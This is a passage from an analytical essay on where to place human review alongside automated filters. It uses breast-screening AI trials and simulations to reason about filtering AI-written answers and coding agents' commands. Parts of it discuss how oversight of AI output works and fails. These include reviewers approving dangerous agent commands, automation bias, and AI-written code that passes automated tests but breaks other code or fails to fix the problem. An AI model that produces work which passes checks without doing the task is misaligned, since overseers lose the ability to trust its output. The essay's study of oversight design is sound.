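Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran the same version of Transpara on old mammograms from one Norwegian hospital. Their data include 949 cancers that screening had found and 305 interval cancers. If radiologists had skipped the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, as in Córdoba, they would have left unread:

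- 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening (2.7%)
- 109 of the 305 interval cancers (36%)

The filter's sensitivity is 97% for cancers detected at screening and 89% when interval cancers are included. The lower figure is harsh on the filter, because some interval cancers weren't yet visible on the mammogram and radiologists had missed all 305. But it is the better guide to what a more careful reader could still find. It is also well above the 76% that the hospital's double reading achieved, so the filter would leave readers plenty of room to improve.

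A much larger study shows why it matters which cancers are counted. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a different product in Norway and found only 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers among the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores. Because that figure covers only cancers that radiologists had found, it makes a weaker case for leaving those mammograms unread than it seems to.

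Eisemann and colleagues' estimate for Germany has the same limit. They calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal", the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%. The difference is small because radiologists found only 20 cancers among those mammograms in the AI group, but the number they overlooked is unknown.

A filter that uses only the image can also miss information from the patient. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 169 of the 1,110 women in the AI group because of symptoms the women had reported. A woman with a lump and a low-scoring mammogram would need another way to reach a doctor if no radiologist read her case.

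Leaving mammograms unread by a radiologist is not yet routine. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers want further studies of the legal and safety questions.

### Images that never reached the software

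Field studies also reveal faults that have little to do with how well software reads a mammogram. GEMINI, a British study, added AI to screening in Aberdeen in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI never received the images of 4,992 women (29.1% of the total) because an old coding error ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. The software's exclusion rules then left out another 1,260 women.

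This did the women no harm, because radiologists read their mammograms as usual. If AI were used as a filter, the outcome would depend on how the system handled images without a score. If it sent them to a radiologist, the fault would take extra time to deal with. If it treated a missing flag as an all-clear, nearly a third of the women would get a letter saying that all was well, although neither the AI nor a radiologist had assessed their mammograms.

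A filter can also receive every image and apply the wrong threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 old British mammograms. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the old mammograms that they had to reset its thresholds. If the software had already been filtering out mammograms, it could have removed too many before anyone noticed.

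### From mammograms to AI-written answers

Breast cancer changes slowly, so a trial that recruited women in 2021 can still guide a screening programme in 2026. The German study updated its AI models three times, but the disease being screened for stayed the same. A company that replaces the language model behind its customer service, however, may get new kinds of error the same day, and tests of its filter on the old model's answers may no longer apply. Tumours also don't adapt to the software, whereas spammers keep changing their messages to get past a filter.

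Screening programmes also know roughly how many cancers to expect. MASAI's radiologists found about five per 1,000 women without AI, so a programme whose rate dropped to three would have good reason to investigate. Knowing what to expect also helps in setting thresholds. Transpara's developers, for example, calibrated it to put about a tenth of mammograms in each risk group. Most companies don't know how many errors their models make, so if a filter starts to flag fewer answers, they can't tell whether the answers have improved or the filter has got worse.

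The readers were also unusually good. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in MASAI had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. They could overrule the software on most of its highest-risk cases and still find more cancers than their colleagues without AI. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, would probably have gained much less from a list sorted by risk, because an alert to reconsider helps only if the person can recognise the error on a second look.

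The German alert should be easy to copy. A coding agent's user could read and approve a command, then see a warning if the filter had flagged it. Warnings would have to stay rare, as they did in Germany, or users would learn to dismiss them.

The cancer registry is the hardest part of MASAI for a company to copy. Without follow-up, MASAI would have reported that screening found 338 cancers in one group and 262 in the other, but not how many it missed. A company has to find missed errors by sampling, but it can run a trial much faster. MASAI needed about 53,000 women in each group and two years of follow-up to observe roughly 90 interval cancers per group. If a pipeline lets through 14 errors in every 1,000 answers, a company could observe as many errors by randomly assigning about 6,400 answers to each arrangement, provided that someone then reads them all carefully enough to find the errors.

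## Where should the human check be placed?

The company with 100,000 AI-written answers has 83 hours of reviewers' time, enough for 5,000 readings at a minute each. So far, reviewers have read only flagged answers. The filter flags 5,000 answers, of which 4,000 are wrong, and misses another 1,000 wrong answers, so its sensitivity (*s*) is 80%. Reviewers recognise 90% of the errors the filter caught (*a*) and 50% of those it missed (*b*).

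The table compares other ways to use the same 5,000 readings, assuming that the filter blocks any flagged answer that nobody reads and that people never reject a sound answer. The borderline answers are the 5,000 that scored just below the filter's threshold, and they include 800 of its 1,000 misses.

| Design | Errors stopped, of 5,000 | Sound answers blocked | Filter's misses that people find |
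|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads anything | 4,000 (80%) | 1,000 | 0 |
| People read every flagged answer | 3,600 (72%) | 0 | 0 |
| People read 4,000 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the rest | 3,685 (74%) | 200 | 5 |
| People read a random 5,000 before the filter runs | 4,025 (80.5%) | 1,000 | 25 |
| A person and the filter judge 4,900 answers independently, and a second person settles disagreements | 4,025 (80.5%) | 950 | 25 |
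| The filter blocks what it flags, and people read the borderline answers | 4,400 (88%) | 1,000 | 400 |

The usual end check stops fewer errors than the filter would alone, because people release 400 errors that the filter had caught. They also release 1,000 sound answers that it had blocked, or two and a half for every error. That tradeoff is poor if the software can rewrite a blocked answer in seconds, but it may be good if a block delays somebody's refund.

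Having people read answers before the filter wastes most of their effort. A random 5,000 answers contain 250 errors. People find 205 of them, but the filter would have caught 180 of those anyway. Independent review has the same problem. If it covered all 100,000 answers, it would stop 90% of errors but take about 101,900 readings. Both designs do measure how many of the errors people find on their own are also caught by the filter. The filter catches 180 of the 205, or 88%, which overstates its true sensitivity because people and the filter tend to find the same errors.

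Lowering the threshold works best because it sends people answers that are doubtful and fairly often wrong. But this depends on letting the filter block the 5,000 answers it originally flagged without anyone reading them. If people had to approve every block, they would have to read 10,000 answers, and would stop 4,000 errors without blocking any sound answers.

Reading a random sample also takes reviewers away from borderline answers. If the company had them read 1,000 of the 90,000 low-scoring answers instead of 1,000 borderline ones, about 80 more errors would get through, and the reviewers would find roughly one error in the sample. But if the low-scoring answers contained 2,000 errors instead of 200, the reviewers would find about 11, and the company would know that its filter was missing a large number of errors.

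*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on fact-checking. Online participants judged whether statements were true, under five arrangements. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain statements along with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made no detectable difference to accuracy. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimate helped, but they gave it too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

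Reviewers can also check more items by reading each one faster. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, describes a choice between re-reading 10% of negative slides at normal speed and giving every negative slide a second look lasting 60 seconds. The advice favoured the quick look because it was as sensitive in preventing missed cases. If a full reading took ten minutes, both options would take the same time. If full re-reading found 80% of the misses in the tenth of slides it covered, it would find 8% of all misses, and the quick look would do better by finding more than 8%.

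*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that staff at a Montreal laboratory examined each of 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds before the main screening, to measure how much the main screening missed.

### How many mammograms to leave unread

The right threshold depends on how many errors the filter removes and how well people read the remaining cases. Bernstein and colleagues calculated both for their 114,229 mammograms. Removing 75% of the caseload would lose 141 cancers that radiologists had found, while removing 36% would lose 30.

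Radiologists might make up for those losses by finding cancers they used to miss among the mammograms that remain. After a 36% cut there are 129 such cancers. If radiologists found 30% of them, they would gain about 39 and the programme would find slightly more cancers than before. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% for illustration, and say that the true rate is unknown. Their counts also give the rate needed to break even at each threshold:

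| Mammograms removed | Cancers lost that radiologists had found | Cancers that radiologists had missed among the rest | Share of those they must now find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 75% | 141 | 66 | over 100% |

Once the software removes more than about 60% of mammograms, radiologists can't make up for the cancers it removes, even if they find every cancer in the remainder. At 36% they could, but something would have to make them read more accurately. Higher prevalence probably isn't enough, since the cut raises the share of mammograms with cancer only from 0.8% to 1.1%. Help from the software might be enough. In the Córdoba trial, radiologists who had such help more than made up for the 11 cancers that the filter removed.

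A programme could also use the saved time for second readings. If it skipped the lowest-scoring 10% of mammograms, it would miss two more cancers. It would take about as long to read the highest-scoring 10% a second time, where radiologists had missed 25 cancers. A second reader who found 30% of those would catch seven or eight, a net gain of about five. The 30% is again only an illustration, and second readings would cause some extra false alarms.

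The same time would find more cancers if it were spent reading the mammograms that a 75% cut removes. Going from a 36% cut to a 75% cut saves about 44,000 readings and misses another 111 cancers, or one for every 400 readings saved. Second readings of the remaining quarter would find one cancer per 1,500 readings at the same 30% rate. A programme with time to spare should therefore lower its threshold before it adds second readers.

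### Simulated readers who listen to the software

Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, simulated several placements of the human check on the same 149,105 screenings from Victoria, Australia. The data include 1,329 cancers, including those that appeared between screenings. In the existing system, two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements.

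| Arrangement | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Readings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 1,061 | 5,861 | 308,091 |
| AI replaces one of the first two readers | 1,094 | 5,507 | 160,132 |
| AI decides the clearest cases, people decide the rest | 1,086 | 5,082 | 59,453 |
| One person reads the 90% with the lowest scores, the existing system handles the others | 1,026 | 6,286 | 166,292 |

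The AI alone had a sensitivity of 75.0%, higher than the average radiologist's 66.3% but lower than the existing system's 79.8%. When the AI decided the clearest cases, the number of readings fell by 81%, and the combined system found 25 more cancers than the existing one. This arrangement resembles the best row in the company's table, where the filter decides the clearest cases alone and people read only the borderline ones.

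Those results assume that the AI doesn't influence anyone's reading. To model that influence, Frazer and colleagues reversed up to half of the human decisions that disagreed with the AI. In one version people gave way only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third whether it was right or wrong.

When the AI replaced one reader, sensitivity fell below that of the existing system only once about 30% of disagreements were decided in the AI's favor, either regardless of who was right or only when it was wrong. Only the third reader sees the AI's verdict, so it can't influence the person who reads first. Sending low-scoring mammograms to one reader was much more vulnerable to the AI's influence, because every reader saw its verdict. This approach matched the existing system's sensitivity if people accepted 15% of the AI's correct objections. If they accepted 50%,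 sensitivity was 3.4 points higher than the existing system's, but if they instead accepted half of its wrong objections, it was 6.7 points lower.

A radiologist working alone generally benefited from deferring to the AI, even indiscriminately, because the AI was more accurate than the average radiologist. Whether automation bias does harm therefore depends partly on what the reviewer would have decided without the AI.

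The simulation did not account for how readers are affected when cancers are more or less common. It also gave the third reader a fixed sensitivity of 97.5%, based on past disagreements between people, but cancers that only an AI flags may be much harder for a person to accept.

### What real arbiters did

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people settled disagreements between the first reader and Google's software. The researchers took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's verdict with the software's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then reviewed the cases that needed arbitration. The women's records covered more than three years, so the study could count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one.

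| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, person and AI | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers flagged | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitration would have spared nearly 3,900 healthy women a recall, and every screening programme needs something like it. But the arbiters also overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls, most of them for cancers that the original readers had missed too, and so discarded most of the AI's additional detections.

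Some of those recalls were correct only by luck. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 where the cancer's true location was known. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still dismissed it.

After arbitration, the person and the AI found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* had calculated a gain of 17.7% for the same version of the software, but it counted cancers flagged before arbitration. A design that looks much better than the one it replaces before the last human decision can therefore be only slightly better after it.

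The number of screening reads halved, while arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 40%.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found a similar difference between designs. Using AI to decide how many people read a mammogram cut initial readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by 11%, with no clear change in cancers found. Using AI as an independent reader also left detection about the same, but its effect on recalls varied with the threshold and the arbitration rules. Most of the studies were simulations, so their results also depend on guesses about what people would have done.

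### People first, then the software

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), two people read each of 10,889 mammograms before they could see the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, people checked her mammogram again.

Reviewers took an extra look at 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. They found one cancer per 122 extra reviews, compared with about one per 205 ordinary readings, and 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The extra reviews were an efficient use of time, even for a service that already reads every mammogram twice.

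It also added 6% to the workload. The researchers therefore simulated a version in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was clear. With the extra reviews included, this version would still have found all the additional cancers, kept recalls about the same and cut human readings by up to 31%. The study has no follow-up for interval cancers yet, so nobody knows how many cancers both the people and the AI missed.

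### What the end check does well

The company's table makes the end check look worse than it often is, because it includes only one kind of error and assigns low odds to people finding what the filter misses. Some filters test for something much narrower than what people care about.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives an example from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. The main analysis used only changes that had passed a filter of automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem.

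The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The AI models were also fairly old by late 2026 (the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5), and they had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. But the maintainers found faults that the tests weren't designed to detect, so running the tests again or adding a similar set wouldn't have helped.

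An end check also takes little work if the filter flags few items, and it can catch a glaring fault before it does harm. An answer in the wrong language or a command that deletes the wrong folder may be obvious to someone who has never studied the filter.

A human check also makes someone responsible for the decision. Frazer and colleagues expect hospitals to most readily adopt designs that keep a person in charge of every case, partly because nobody has settled who is legally responsible when software decides alone. The NHS breast programme requires two human readers. But people should be responsible only for what they can see. A reviewer can reasonably answer for the flagged items they approved, but not for the ones that never reached them, so someone else has to answer for the threshold that determines what gets flagged.

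### When software can take over

People may still be useful because they know something the software doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did better when they had the patient's background information, but not, on average, when they had an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

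*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows what follows from that mistake. If people and the AI have largely the same information, then once the AI is more accurate than people working alone, it also outperforms people who have its help. If they share less information, the AI has to be more accurate by some margin before this happens, because people still contribute information it lacks.

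Fact-checking may already have reached that point. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, people clearly added value. When the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best arrangement still assigned some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That estimate applies to untrained participants judging statements from a database, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

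Replacing the human check is defensible when the automated check does better on the same cases, judged against independently established errors, and people would find few of the errors it misses. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes close to meeting these conditions, because the testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode, although a project's owner might add more. The case for replacement is also weaker when a single miss can do irreversible harm, because the human check may then be worth keeping even if *b* is small.

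People would still decide how many misses are acceptable, read random samples of what the software passes, hear appeals against its blocks and handle items it can't process. For example, Google's mammography software excluded 8.7% of the women in Warren and colleagues' study, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images.

They would also have to notice when the software stops behaving as it did in testing. At two London services, Google's software was flagging 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%, and researchers had to reset its thresholds. The researchers could tell that the software's rates were too high partly because people were still reading the same mammograms.
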